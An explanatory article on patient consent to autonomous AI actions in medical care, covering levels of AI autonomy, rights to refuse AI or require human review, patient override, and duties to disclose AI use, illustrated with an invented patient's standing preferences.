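# Patient consent to autonomous AI actions in medical care: refusing AI, requiring human review and overriding decisions

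## What it means for AI to act in a patient's care

Patient consent to autonomous AI actions concerns how much say patients should have when software carries out a step in their medical care, such as renewing a prescription, without a person approving it first. Most medical AI so far has only given advice, such as marking a suspicious area on a scan or listing likely diagnoses, and a clinician (a doctor, nurse or other licensed professional) decides what to do. That is starting to change. Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI service in a state pilot. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) says the pilot is designed to end with the system working on its own. In September 2026 ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, announced the teams for a four-year, $62.7 million programme that will try to build an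 AI agent able to give people with heart failure some care autonomously between visits.

Medicine has old rules about consent to treatment and newer ones about consent to the use of health data. The people who wrote them were mostly not thinking about software that acts, so it takes some work to see what the rules imply for it.

### From drafting to acting alone

Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) compares the shift to agentic AI to going from a navigation system, which suggests routes, to a robotaxi, which drives the passenger. Medicine has more steps between suggesting and acting than this comparison shows.

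An AI system has the least autonomy when it only drafts text for a clinician. For example, a radiology tool fills in a report template with candidate findings, and a radiologist corrects the text and signs it. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) proposes three levels of autonomy for medical agents and puts report drafting at the lowest, where a clinician must confirm every decision.

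An AI recommendation is an output that changes nothing until a person acts on it. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, an analysis of European data protection law, gives the example of a tool that labels a photograph of a skin lesion benign or malignant. The clinician can look at both the photograph and the label before making the diagnosis. This review matters because the clinician may have information that the software lacks. Managed Healthcare Executive relays an example in which an algorithm that watches for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might advise fluids and an antibiotic for a patient with kidney failure, whom that treatment would kill. If the algorithm only recommends the treatment, a doctor can catch the error before the patient receives it.

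A system can also act after approval. An agent might prepare blood test and drug orders for a newly admitted patient, which the hospital's software sends once a doctor approves them. This is close to drafting, except that a single click from the doctor executes the orders. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, call this level "human-confirmed execution" and ask for approval that is explicit, informed and specific to the case. By that standard, a doctor who approves a general protocol has not approved what the software later does for a particular patient.

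Finally, a system can act alone. It takes a patient's answers to some questions, checks them against its rules and sends the prescription renewal to the pharmacy. This is an autonomous AI action, meaning a step in care that an AI system carries out and that takes effect without a person approving it first. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* describes accountability as depending on keeping recommending, authorising and executing separate, with a licensed clinician or other named person as the decision-maker of record. When a system acts alone, nobody authorises the action for the individual patient.

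A quick way to tell how autonomously a system acts is to ask what happens if every human involved does nothing. The draft report stays unsigned, the lesion undiagnosed and the prepared orders in the queue, but the renewal still goes through.

This test is useful because the word "autonomous" has a looser meaning in American medicine. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains CPT, the set of codes that US insurers use to track and pay for medical services, and the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which its editors revised in May 2026, sorts autonomous software into three levels:

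- At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician must implement or reject it.
- At Level II it must leave a reasonable opportunity to cancel an impending action, for example by sending an alert.
- At Level III it starts the treatment itself and continues unless a clinician steps in.

Level I is a recommendation, although it is labelled autonomous. Level II already counts as autonomous action, because the action goes ahead even if the doctor misses the alert and never approves it. The looser use of "autonomous", which includes software that only reaches a conclusion, dates from the taxonomy's beginnings. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) gives an eye examination for diabetic damage as its example of an autonomous service, because the software reaches its conclusion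 without a physician interpreting the images, though someone still has to treat the eye.

Not every check before an AI acts involves a person's approval. Updoc, one of the companies in the ARPA-H programme, plans a rules system, built by clinicians, that tests each proposed action against approved protocols before it is carried out. This may well be a good safeguard, perhaps better than review by a tired doctor, but the check is still made by software.

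One product can operate at several of these levels at once, so Liu and Liu classify a task and its action within a particular workflow rather than the software as a whole. Their paper is a viewpoint and offers no evidence that any level is safe, but this way of classifying seems right. Asking patients whether they accept AI in their care is too broad a question if the same system drafts letters, suggests doses and renews prescriptions.

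### Three controls a patient might have

The bluntest control is to limit or refuse AI by keeping it out of a task or out of one's care altogether. A patient might object only to software acting and be happy for her doctor to consult it, or she might object to both. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, argues that a right to refuse is meaningful only where a clinically reasonable alternative exists. For a patient with no doctor within reach, refusing AI may mean going without care.

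A patient might instead require prior review, in which a clinician checks and approves an AI action before it takes effect. Retrospective review, where the clinician checks afterwards, protects that patient less. It can expose a faulty system and protect later patients, but the current patient may already have taken the medication. Software agents outside medicine often have something like prior review built in. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes agents whose users can specify, before the agent starts, when it must stop and ask. In a clinic, the patient is usually not the user. The clinic or the vendor configures the system, so a patient who wants prior review depends on them to set it up.

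The remaining control is patient override, in which the patient stops, reverses or declines an AI action or recommendation. It differs from clinician override, in which a clinician rejects an AI output or sets aside a patient's recorded preference. Setting aside a recorded preference goes against the patient's stated wishes, even when the clinician has a good reason.

The value of a patient's override depends on how much of the AI's action can still be stopped. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself, not on who authorised it. A patient can cancel a prescription renewal without harm before the pharmacy fills it. If she falls after a week on too high a dose, she can stop taking the tablets but cannot undo the fall.

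A series of reversible steps can still put a patient at risk. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical traveller on warfarin, a blood thinner that needs regular blood tests. Under a protocol that clinicians have approved, an agent postpones the test, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was fine and closes the task. Each step is defensible and easy to reverse, but closing the task may delete the only reminder that a test is due. If the patient never learns that there is something to override, being able to override the agent does little to help.

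Refusing AI, requiring human review and overriding decisions are separate controls, and having one does not give a patient the others. A patient may accept AI but want a clinician to approve dose changes beforehand. Another may let AI adjust a dose without prior review if she is notified and has a day to override the change. A clinician's approval does not establish that the patient agrees, because the clinician checks whether the dose is medically right and the patient may have other reasons for not wanting it.

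### What informed consent covers

Informed consent has four standard elements. The patient must have capacity, meaning that she can take in the relevant information, weigh it and communicate a choice. The clinician must tell her the treatment's purpose, its risks and the alternatives, including no treatment. She must understand enough of this to decide, and she must decide voluntarily, without coercion or manipulation. An adult with capacity may also refuse treatment, even when her doctors think the refusal unwise. Much of this happens informally, and patients rarely sign a form for a repeat prescription of blood pressure tablets.

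On this account, the patient agrees to or refuses the treatment. It is much less clear that her consent extends to how a person or an AI system chose it. A patient can always decline tablets that an AI system renewed, but then she goes without them. She probably wants the same tablets from a human prescriber, and the right to refuse treatment does not by itself entitle her to that.

Clinicians have tended to treat AI as one more source to consult. In the Welsh focus groups reported in *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales*, healthcare professionals saw no need for consent when AI only helps a clinician who then makes the decision. This view does not carry over to AI that acts on its own, because it assumes that a clinician makes the decision.

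Disclosure and understanding also get harder. *Hype vs Reality in the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Workflows* notes that a system which keeps learning may outdate the explanation that the patient received when she agreed. Olenski (2026), in *AI is forcing healthcare to decide whose autonomy it will protect*, raises an earlier problem: an algorithm may already have determined which appointment a patient gets offered, or which of her messages reaches a nurse, before anyone asks her to agree to anything. On the other side, a patient who had to consent to every algorithm in a hospital would do little else. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* suggests making disclosure proportionate, so that patients hear about AI when it meaningfully influences diagnosis or treatment, or when it deals with them directly. (Whether the law requires this depends on the country.)

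### Why agreeing to data use is different

The finer-grained forms of consent come largely from research and data sharing. Under broad consent, a person agrees once to a wide range of future uses, many of them unknown at the time, as donors to a biobank (a store of samples for research) commonly do. Granular consent lets a person make separate choices for different uses or actions. Dynamic consent records these choices in a digital system where the person receives information and can change them over time. *Ethics of AI in healthcare*, a scoping review, describes dynamic consent as a way for patients to manage their data sharing and withdraw it whenever they like.

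Granular and dynamic consent often appear together, but either can exist without the other. A paper form with twelve boxes to tick is granular but fixed, while an app with a single on/off switch is dynamic but not granular.

Agreeing to let AI act is different from agreeing to share data, though these tools may turn out to work for both. When a patient lets a hospital train a model on her records, the main risk is to her privacy, and her own treatment need not change. Letting a system alter her dose puts her body at risk, and the harm may come within days. Before sharing data, she might ask who sees her records and how long they keep them, whereas before allowing dose changes she might ask how often the system gets it wrong and who would notice. Leaving a data-sharing scheme can stop future uses of her records, which may be all she wanted. If she withdraws permission for dose changes, however,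 any change already made stays in place until someone corrects it.

Consent to share data does not imply consent to let AI act in a patient's care, or vice versa. Evidence that patients happily share data is therefore little help in predicting whether they would let software prescribe.

### An example patient

Ruth is an invented patient of 61 with high blood pressure and depression. She takes hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic, for the first and sertraline, an antidepressant, for the second. Her blood pressure has been steady for years and she finds renewals a chore. A dose increase once made her faint. Her depression is something she wants to discuss only with her doctor. So she gives her clinic three instructions:

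- AI may renew her blood pressure tablets without anyone checking first.
- A clinician must approve any change to the dose of those tablets.
- No AI may be involved in her antidepressant.

Each is a standing preference, a recorded instruction that applies to future AI actions until it expires or she changes it. Together they form a granular consent, in which she accepts autonomous action for one task, requires prior review for another and refuses AI for a third.

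A person who knew Ruth could probably follow these instructions, but software would soon have trouble with them. If the pharmacy runs out of 25 mg tablets, the system might send a prescription for two 12.5 mg tablets a day instead. That changes the prescription but not the daily dose, and Ruth did not say which of the two she meant.

Ruth's instruction about her antidepressant is harder to apply. Her diuretic, hydrochlorothiazide, and her antidepressant, sertraline, can each lower the level of sodium in the blood, and the risk is greater when a patient takes both. A system has to take the sertraline into account to renew the diuretic safely. If Ruth meant that no AI should renew, change or advise on her antidepressant, she might well let the system read it on her medication list when renewing the diuretic. If she meant that no AI should process anything about her depression, the system cannot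 safely renew the diuretic, so following her third instruction prevents it from following her first.

### Four positions

People take roughly four positions on how much force Ruth's instructions should have. Some support a right to refuse AI or require a human, and think her clinic should honour her instructions, at least where a reasonable alternative exists. Others would tell her plainly what AI does in her care but give her no veto over it. A third group wants regulators and institutions, which can test these systems, to decide which tasks AI may perform for all patients, including Ruth. A fourth group would let her consent to AI task by task and revise her permissions as her health, her opinions or the software changes.

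## The case for a right to refuse AI or require a human

Much of the case for letting patients refuse medical AI comes from Thomas Ploug, a Danish philosopher, and Søren Holm, a doctor and philosopher. In 2020 they argued that patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning, for three reasons. First, physicians help patients form their own preferences and values and act on them. Second, AI systems can be biased, and it is hard to see how they reach their conclusions. Third, patients may have rational concerns about how AI in health care will change society.

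Ploug and Holm wrote about AI that gives advice, about six years before Utah's renewal pilot, and deliberately left out AI that carries out treatment, such as a surgical robot. A patient who may refuse an AI recommendation can presumably also refuse an autonomous AI action on the same matter, since the action has less human oversight. Yu argues that protection should increase with AI's authority, the harm it could do and how hard that harm is to reverse, which supports the same conclusion.

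The scope of such a right is less clear. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, distinguishes a weak right to refuse care that AI plans entirely by itself from a strong right to refuse care in which AI plays any part. When AI only advises, a clinician is always involved, so the weak right doesn't apply and a patient who wants to refuse AI would need the strong one. Once AI renews prescriptions alone, Ruth could use the weak right to insist that a person make the decision, without having to tell that person which software to avoid.

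Ploug and Holm's own version falls somewhere between the two. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, describe a right to have physicians alone make the diagnosis and plan the treatment, but not a right to avoid AI equipment altogether. A patient could presumably stop her doctor from asking an AI system what is wrong with her, but could not object to a scanner that uses machine learning to sharpen its images. (A scanner that also circles a suspicious spot would be a harder case.)

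### The doctor's part in a patient's values

Ploug and Holm call explaining a diagnosis a moral act, because the doctor has to judge how much the patient can take in, what she wants to know and where she is vulnerable, so that the patient can choose in line with her own interests. Someone offered a gruelling treatment may not know how she weighs extra months of life against quality of life until she has talked it through with a doctor.

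Software can also come with values built in. Hatherley, who rejects the strong right, gives the example of DreaMed Advisor Pro, which recommends insulin doses to control blood sugar in people with diabetes. Pursuing that goal can push blood sugar dangerously low, and some patients would accept looser control to avoid this. Hatherley replies that a medical textbook can have the same built-in values, and that a clinician who knows about them can discuss them with the patient. That is a good answer for AI recommendations, but it works much less well if the system changes the dose itself, because the clinician and patient may never have that discussion.

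This argument therefore supports requiring a human, but not refusing all AI. Prior review by a clinician may not be enough, though. A clinician who approves forty dose changes in a row without speaking to any of the patients has helped none of them decide what they want. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* describes a proposed EU charter of digital patients' rights that includes a right to meaningful human contact, which fits the argument better. On this argument, Ruth has a good reason to keep decisions about her antidepressant with her doctor. She has much less reason to stop software from reading her medication list, and almost none to want a human for the renewals she finds a chore.

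### Bias and opacity

If nobody can see how a system reached its output, a patient who gets a different diagnosis from her neighbour cannot tell whether the difference is medical or the result of bias. *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2020) cites a study of a prediction algorithm widely used by health care providers. Correcting its racial bias would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. That algorithm influenced who got help but did not treat anyone, whereas a system that acted on a similar bias would affect the patient's care directly.

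Doctors are biased too, and Hatherley calls it a double standard to warn patients about AI's biases but not about doctors'. Ploug and Holm argued in 2020 that teamwork, ethics training, malpractice suits and the fear of a bad reputation restrain doctors' biases. Hatherley doubts that these work very well, and points out that developers also face lawsuits and bad publicity. In their paper on contesting diagnoses, Ploug and Holm concede that clinicians are arguably black boxes too, and they see no difference that would justify holding only AI to account.

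Ploug and Holm's later work has a better argument for treating AI differently. They point out that a locked model, one that has stopped learning, repeats a wrong answer each time it is run on the same data. A doctor may reconsider if a patient challenges the decision.

Human review only partly addresses bias and opacity. A clinician who has examined the patient can notice when the output does not fit the case, but one who sees only the output knows little more than the patient does and may approve it because of automation bias. Bias and opacity can therefore justify refusing some AI even when a clinician reviews it, which the argument about values could not.

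Neither objection is a reason to refuse all medical AI. Hirmiz (2024), in the philosophy dissertation *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, considers both and concludes that neither justifies keeping AI out of medicine. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, make a narrower claim that is easier to defend. They discuss large language models that advise clinicians, and argue that refusal can be rational when developers have not shown that a model works for people like the patient. On this view, the strength of the objection depends on the system and the person. If Ruth's renewals run on a short list of written rules that her clinic can read, she has little reason to object that they are opaque.

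### Concerns about society

Only the argument about society would justify refusing AI however well a clinician reviews its output, because review does not address concerns about AI's social effects. According to Hatherley, Ploug and Holm consider such a concern rational if the patient can give a consistent account of how society might end up in an undesirable state, and if that account fits the scientific evidence and the reasonable judgement of informed people. Their examples are that AI may outmatch physicians, that diagnosis may become a monopoly and that AI systems may take control of key institutions.

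In 2023 Ploug and Holm described the right as protecting the citizen as a political actor. On this view, refusing AI is something like a boycott. At least some patients think this way. *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* reports on focus groups whose participants were generally open to AI in radiology, but staff cuts and the replacement of radiologists were major reasons they would reject it.

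Hatherley objects that the same argument would give every patient a right to be treated outside managed care, the American arrangement in which insurers control costs by limiting which doctors and treatments they pay for. People have long had rational concerns about managed care, but those concerns do not establish such a right. Running AI and non-AI services side by side would also be expensive, and would take money and staff from other care. As a fallback, Ploug and Holm suggest that a patient could at least demand less AI. Hatherley thinks this severely weakens their rationale, which is probably true if the patient wants to boycott AI. But Ruth is asking for less AI, since she wants it for one drug and not for another.

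Temsah and colleagues distinguish a patient's claim to keep AI out of her care from a claim that the hospital must supply the staff, time and systems for a separate human service. They think the first claim can be strong, especially where privacy or a consequential automated decision is at stake, and that the second is harder to justify. The boycott comparison suggests the same. A shopper can avoid a supermarket for any reason, but this does not oblige the supermarket to stock what she would rather buy. One patient's refusal will also barely affect whether a company monopolises diagnosis, so concern about society is a weak basis for asking a hospital to spend much on her.

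### Resting the right on autonomy

Iñigo de Miguel Beriain, who replied to Ploug and Holm later in 2020, agrees that patients should have the right but not that it should depend on their concerns being rational. Deciding which concerns qualify would mean judging each patient's ideology or religion. De Miguel Beriain would base the right on social pluralism and individual autonomy. Medicine already works this way in other areas. Hospitals that respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion do so without judging whether the religious belief behind it is sound.

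He would limit the right in three circumstances:

- when honouring it would conflict with a physician's duty not to cause a patient unnecessary harm or provide futile treatment;
- when the right would cost too much to implement;
- when recognising it would deprive other patients of their own right to adequate care.

On this basis, Ruth can object to AI without a theory of how it will change society. She can object to AI that a doctor reviews as well as to AI that acts alone, and the limits then determine whether she gets what she asks for. A clinician could renew her blood pressure tablets in a few minutes, so none of the limits seems to rule this out. If she asked for a radiologist to read her scan without AI, in a hospital that had reorganised its radiology department around AI, she might take the radiologist's time from someone who needed it more.

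A doctor who believes that AI gives better care could use the limit about harm to override almost any refusal. Patients would then have less freedom to refuse software than to refuse treatment, which would be odd. The limit makes more sense if it applies only to the alternative a doctor must provide. Ruth could then decline an AI reading of her scan, but she could not require a doctor to provide a substitute that the doctor thinks is unsafe.

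### Contesting a diagnosis

Some patients will be happy for AI to take part in their care and will only want to argue with the result. European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. Ploug and Holm think a bare right to disagree is empty, because a patient cannot argue effectively with a diagnosis if she does not know how it came about. They identify four dimensions on which she might contest one, and thirteen pieces of information that she would need:

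- To contest the use of her data, she would need to know what types of personal data the system used and where they came from.
- To contest bias, she would need to know what data the developers trained the system on, who labelled that data and what biases anyone has tested for.
- To contest performance, she would need to know how well the system performs, how testers measured this, which facts about her mattered most, what the alternative diagnoses were and how probable, and what would cause a reconsideration.
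- To contest the division of labour, she would need to know what part AI played, what part health professionals played and who is responsible for the decision.

Most patients will not want all this, and Ploug and Holm do not propose reciting it to them. The only thing patients must always be told is that a clinician used AI advice. Developers and hospitals would need to have the rest ready, and hospitals would have to train staff to explain it. After a complaint of bias, staff might also rerun the system on that patient's case with some details changed, to see whether the diagnosis changes.

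The proposal asks for more than the usual tools for explaining AI provide, but it does not rule out the most complex models, because no one has to trace every calculation in a neural network. According to Ploug and Holm's *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025), most of these tools show which features a system relies on in general when it diagnoses a condition. A patient is more likely to ask why it diagnosed her, or why it chose this condition and not the one her neighbour has with the same symptoms. If she hears that a certain test result matters a great deal, and she has never had that test, the explanation will only make her more suspicious. A heat map laid over an X-ray has a similar weakness, since it marks the area that mattered without showing why it mattered.

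Their examples are mostly systems that sort patients or images into categories. A chatbot will readily answer "why this and not that?", but a fluent answer may not describe how the system reached its conclusion.

Contesting an action is harder than contesting a diagnosis because the action can take effect before anyone reviews the complaint. If the system renews Ruth's tablets based on an old blood pressure reading and she points this out, her complaint only starts a retrospective review unless it also pauses the renewal.

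### A second opinion, possibly from another AI

A second opinion is an assessment of a diagnosis or treatment plan by someone who has not been influenced by the first doctor's view. Ploug and Holm argue that patients should have a right to one whenever AI is used in their diagnosis, and that the health system should have a duty to arrange it.

The argument for a second opinion starts from a right to protect oneself against harm. Even a well-regulated AI system will sometimes be wrong. A patient who refuses it avoids its mistakes but also loses its benefits, and nobody corrects the inaccuracy or bias that worried her. If the benefits become large, people may stop refusing, much as they click through consent forms to get what they want. A second opinion lets the patient use the AI and still have someone check it.

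That check need not come from a physician. Ploug and Holm expect doctors who work with AI every day to defer to it more and perhaps to lose some of their skill, in which case a doctor's view may no longer be independent. A second AI system might also be cheaper than a second doctor. It would have to be a different system, because a locked model would give the same answer again. They don't say how different it must be. This matters because two products from different companies may share an underlying model or similar training data, and could then make the same mistake while appearing to confirm each other.

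A right to a second opinion does not guarantee a human one. Ploug and Holm see some merit in letting the patient choose between an AI opinion and a doctor's, but they allow that evidence on cost and performance may eventually favour offering AI alone. A second opinion from an AI might satisfy a patient who is worried about accuracy, but it would not help one who wants to talk her options over with a doctor, or who objects to AI's growing role in society.

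Ploug and Holm also argue that patients should have a right to AI diagnoses that no doctor can explain, if these are likely to be better. In Europe, this would add to the existing right under Article 22 of the GDPR not to be subject to certain decisions that software makes alone. People who defend a right to refuse AI need not want less of it, though they can easily sound as if they do. On Ploug and Holm's view, a clinic that insisted on a worse human decision would also be failing the patient. Their argument is about diagnosis, but Ruth's wish to have her tablets renewed without anyone checking first is similar.

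### Preferences that risk rules leave out

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes medical AI as high risk and strictly regulates the companies that provide it and the organisations that use it. The Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare* summarises a 2025 commentary in which Ploug, Holm and three colleagues argue that these rules neglect individual patients' preferences, overlook the long-term and system-wide effects of AI, and give patients little say in how regulation works.

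Even a perfectly safe system could fail to accommodate patients' different preferences. Software that looks for cancer needs a threshold for raising an alarm. A lower threshold misses fewer cancers but sends more healthy people for biopsies. One patient may dread a missed tumour and another a needless operation, and a regulator who approves one setting for everybody cannot satisfy both.

The commentary calls for patients to have rights to:

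- request an explanation;
- give or withdraw consent;
- seek a second opinion;
- refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without their consent.

The last of these would cover, for example, software that looks for signs of depression in people's public posts. It concerns the use of data, whereas the other three concern AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. None of the four is quite a right to human care. The commentary seems to treat refusing AI as part of consent, and withdrawing consent does not determine what the hospital must then offer. Holm (2024), in slides for a talk in Basel, did list a right to refuse AI or receive "human only" care.

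The commentary would add rights to risk rules rather than replace them. Ploug and Holm had already argued in 2023 that regulation by risk is necessary, partly because it spares patients some of the work of protecting themselves. They object that it works on whole populations and lets regulators decide which risks are acceptable without asking the individual patients who bear them.

### If AI becomes better than doctors

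Improvements in AI affect the three original arguments for a right to refuse it differently. One objection is that the right becomes pointless as AI improves, because refusing a system that diagnoses more accurately than most doctors seems to mean choosing worse care. Ploug and Holm accept part of this objection, since they expect patients to stop refusing AI as its benefits grow.

Evidence that AI outperforms doctors weakens the argument from bias most. A patient cannot sensibly refuse a system because of bias if good evidence shows that, for people like her, it is both more accurate and less biased than the available doctors. A better average across all patients would not be enough to show this. The system may well remain opaque, but that matters less when its results are good. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding how it works, because trials show that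 it is effective.

The argument from values mostly still holds, because a system can assess the disease correctly without establishing what the patient wants. But the argument depends on doctors being better than software at helping patients work that out. Hirmiz argued in 2024 that AI has only a limited capacity for compassion, communication and building trust. That claim rests partly on what the technology can do, which has changed a great deal since. If some patients turn out to talk more freely to software, the argument would still support offering a human to patients who want one, but not requiring one for everybody.

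Concerns about AI's effects on society become stronger as AI improves. One of Ploug and Holm's initial concerns was that AI might outmatch physicians, and hospitals will rely more heavily on a system that does. Temsah and colleagues warn that clinicians may lose skills as language models become routine, which would make care without them riskier. A patient who objects to medicine's dependence on AI would then have more reason to refuse it, but would take a greater risk by refusing. De Miguel Beriain's limits would also apply more often, as human-only care became more expensive and compared less well with care that uses AI.

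The objection is weaker against requiring a human than against refusing AI, because the patient can have the clinician's judgement without giving up the system's. If Ruth has a clinician approve her dose changes, she may lose only a little time, though she could lose more if the clinician overrules a system that was right.

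## The case for telling patients without giving them a veto

A patient might be entitled to know that AI was used in her care without being entitled to refuse it. People who take this view object to secrecy but think the clinician should choose the tools. They are mostly considering AI recommendations, not autonomous AI actions.

Much of the view's appeal comes from comparing AI with other tools doctors use. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, point out that doctors already use software that reads heart tracings, risk calculators and UpToDate, an online reference that summarises medical evidence. These affect treatment, yet doctors rarely discuss them with patients. Some patients see AI the same way, including one interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* who compared the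 doctor to a plumber, whose choice of tools is the plumber's own business. In the focus groups for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a bioinformatician wondered whether surgeons would next need permission for each type of suture, and what should happen if a patient demanded one that the surgeon thought wrong.

The suture example is a good argument against a veto but not against disclosure, since a surgeon can tell a patient which suture she plans to use and still make the choice herself.

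AI also differs from a suture or a textbook in ways that a patient might care about. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, note that AI tools are harder to explain, have a patchier record of clinical benefit, usually prompt an action instead of supplying information, and almost always reach clinicians unrequested. A doctor opens a textbook because she has a question, whereas an alert appears whether or not she has one. (A doctor who types a question into a chatbot is closer to the textbook case.)

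Stein and colleagues put more weight on patients' stated wish to know. They surveyed 21 members of patient and family advisory councils at nine hospital sites in one American health network. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.48 to the statement that all patients should be informed about how AI is used in their care, but only 3.33 to the statement that patients should be able to opt out. That is close to the position described here. The respondents were few, mostly white, highly educated and already advising hospitals, so their answers are weak evidence about patients in general.

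### A duty to disclose

*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, 2026), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, makes the legal case for disclosure without a veto. It opens with a patient whose trusted doctor tells her that an MRI scan shows no tumour. Weeks later she learns that an algorithm ruled out the cancer. The doctor never mentioned it and, according to Rodriguez, no law required the doctor to. Rodriguez objects that, even if the result was correct, the patient relied on her doctor to do the reasoning, and informed consent law still assumes the doctor did.

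Radiology is the main example because AI already influences so much of a radiologist's work. It sorts the scans waiting to be read, flags suspected abnormalities and gives the radiologist a first impression to work from. Rodriguez argues that software can in practice become a co-author of the diagnosis while the patient sees only the radiologist's signature.

Rodriguez proposes an Algorithmic Disclosure Rule that would require clinicians to disclose the use of AI once it is more than a background tool and contributes meaningfully to a judgment about diagnosis or treatment. The legal argument is that a reasonable patient would consider the AI's role relevant to her decision, which is the test American courts associate with *Canterbury v. Spence*.

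The trigger is easy to apply at the extremes. Software that sharpens an image is presumably in the background, and software that rules out a tumour is a participant. Software that sorts the worklist is harder to classify. It affects only the order in which a radiologist reads the scans, but that order matters a great deal to a patient with a brain bleed whose scan is near the bottom. A radiologist may also be unable to say afterwards whether a flag changed her reading of a particular scan. The rule would probably be more workable if it depended on what a tool is designed to do rather than on how much it influenced each case.

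Rodriguez supports the rule with three situations in which courts already treat the decision-maker's identity or role as relevant to a patient's autonomy: a different surgeon takes over, a trainee participates, or someone outside the hospital reads a test. Rodriguez infers only a duty to disclose from these situations, but they differ in what a patient can do once she knows. If she learns beforehand that a different surgeon will operate, she can call off the operation. She can often ask that a trainee not take part. If an outside company reads her scan, she can perhaps ask for another reading, but she rarely gets to choose who does the first. AI that only advises a radiologist seems most like the outside reading, where disclosure may be all a patient can expect. AI that carries out a step in her care is more like the new surgeon, which supports a stronger right than the one Rodriguez proposes.

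The rule would protect what Rodriguez calls "evaluative legitimacy", the patient's right to know who or what exercised authority over her care. It would not require anyone to explain how the model works, let the patient veto it or provide a human-only alternative. These limits make the rule much easier to adopt, because a hospital could comply without paying for a second radiology service, even if nobody can explain the model's output. Rodriguez suggests introducing the rule through professional guidance, hospital policies, labels on AI products and the decision aids that help patients compare treatments. It could later extend from radiology to pathology, cancer care and general decision support.

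A patient who knows about the AI but cannot refuse it can still ask whether the radiologist looked at the whole scan or only at the flagged areas, and she can seek a second opinion. She may also simply want to know, which Stein and colleagues consider a good enough reason to tell her.

### Matching disclosure to risk and to what patients can do

Mello and colleagues are more selective than Rodriguez about what to tell patients. They propose that a health care organisation judge each tool by its risk of causing physical harm and by whether the patient has a meaningful opportunity to act on the information. These two factors determine whether the organisation should ask for the patient's consent, tell her about the tool or do neither.

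| | Patient can act on the information | Patient can do little with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher risk of physical harm** | Ask for consent | Tell |
| **Lower risk of physical harm** | Tell | Neither |

The risk depends on how hazardous the tool is, how likely its errors are to reach patients and how severe the harm could be. A patient can act on the information if she can opt out or if knowing about the AI would lead her to behave in ways that serve her interests. For example, a patient cannot opt out of an email she has already received from her clinic, but if she knows that AI drafted it, she may read it more carefully and be quicker to question something odd.

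*Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of teaching slides by Mello, includes an invented case that shows why some dangerous tools would call for notice but not consent. A hospital program scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse if it calculates at least a 25% risk of sepsis. It sends no alert for Mr. Park, whose unusual baseline readings come from other illnesses and recent surgery, and he dies. Mello uses the case to discuss who is liable. The case also fits the top right cell of the table, because the potential harm is severe but a patient recovering from surgery can't realistically monitor himself for sepsis. Telling him about the program would have been honest but probably wouldn't have saved him.

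When a hospital does tell patients about a tool, Mello recommends covering six things:

- that the hospital is using an AI tool;
- what the tool does;
- roughly how it works, including the clinician's role;
- why the organisation thinks it improves care;
- how the organisation monitors its performance, including in subgroups of patients;
- any choice the patient has about its use.

Yu would also tell patients which decisions the AI can influence and which remain under human control. The statement "We use AI to support your care" meets neither standard, because it could describe either a spelling checker or a system that chooses drug doses.

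Mello and colleagues give two reasons for not disclosing everything. Hospital patients already receive more information than many can absorb, and disclosure can put people off something that helps them. The paper cites evidence that patients found messages drafted by AI more empathetic than those written by physicians, but rated them significantly lower once they knew AI was involved. The lower ratings are a real drawback of disclosure, but they don't show that patients' health suffered. They are also an uncomfortable reason for not telling patients, because the same reasoning would justify hiding anything patients dislike.

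### Is a patient's agency all or nothing?

One of the most detailed critiques of this framework, *Consent All the Way Down*, comes from Stanford Law School, part of Mello's own university. It objects that the framework treats agency as binary, with patients either able to act on the information or not. A patient who knows about a tool but lacks the expertise to judge its output has more agency than one who knows nothing, but less than the framework assumes.

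The commentary's main example is a daughter who learns that AI wrote the nursing summary about her mother. Mello and colleagues suggest that she may then open the record, look for mistakes and omissions, and alert the next nurse. She would need time, interest in checking, and some idea of what the note should contain. The commentary also calls it inconsistent to describe patients as overloaded with information and then rely on them to check AI's work.

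The charge of inconsistency seems weaker than the rest. One line at the top of a note is much less to absorb than a stack of forms on admission. The daughter doesn't need a nurse's training to notice that the summary leaves out her mother's penicillin allergy, though she would be far less likely to notice a wrong fluid balance. Her agency therefore depends on who she is and on what kind of mistake the software makes, and a hospital that sets one policy per tool cannot take account of either. This does not defeat the framework, because any policy has to draw a line somewhere. The framework would become dangerous if a hospital started to count notified relatives as a safety check.

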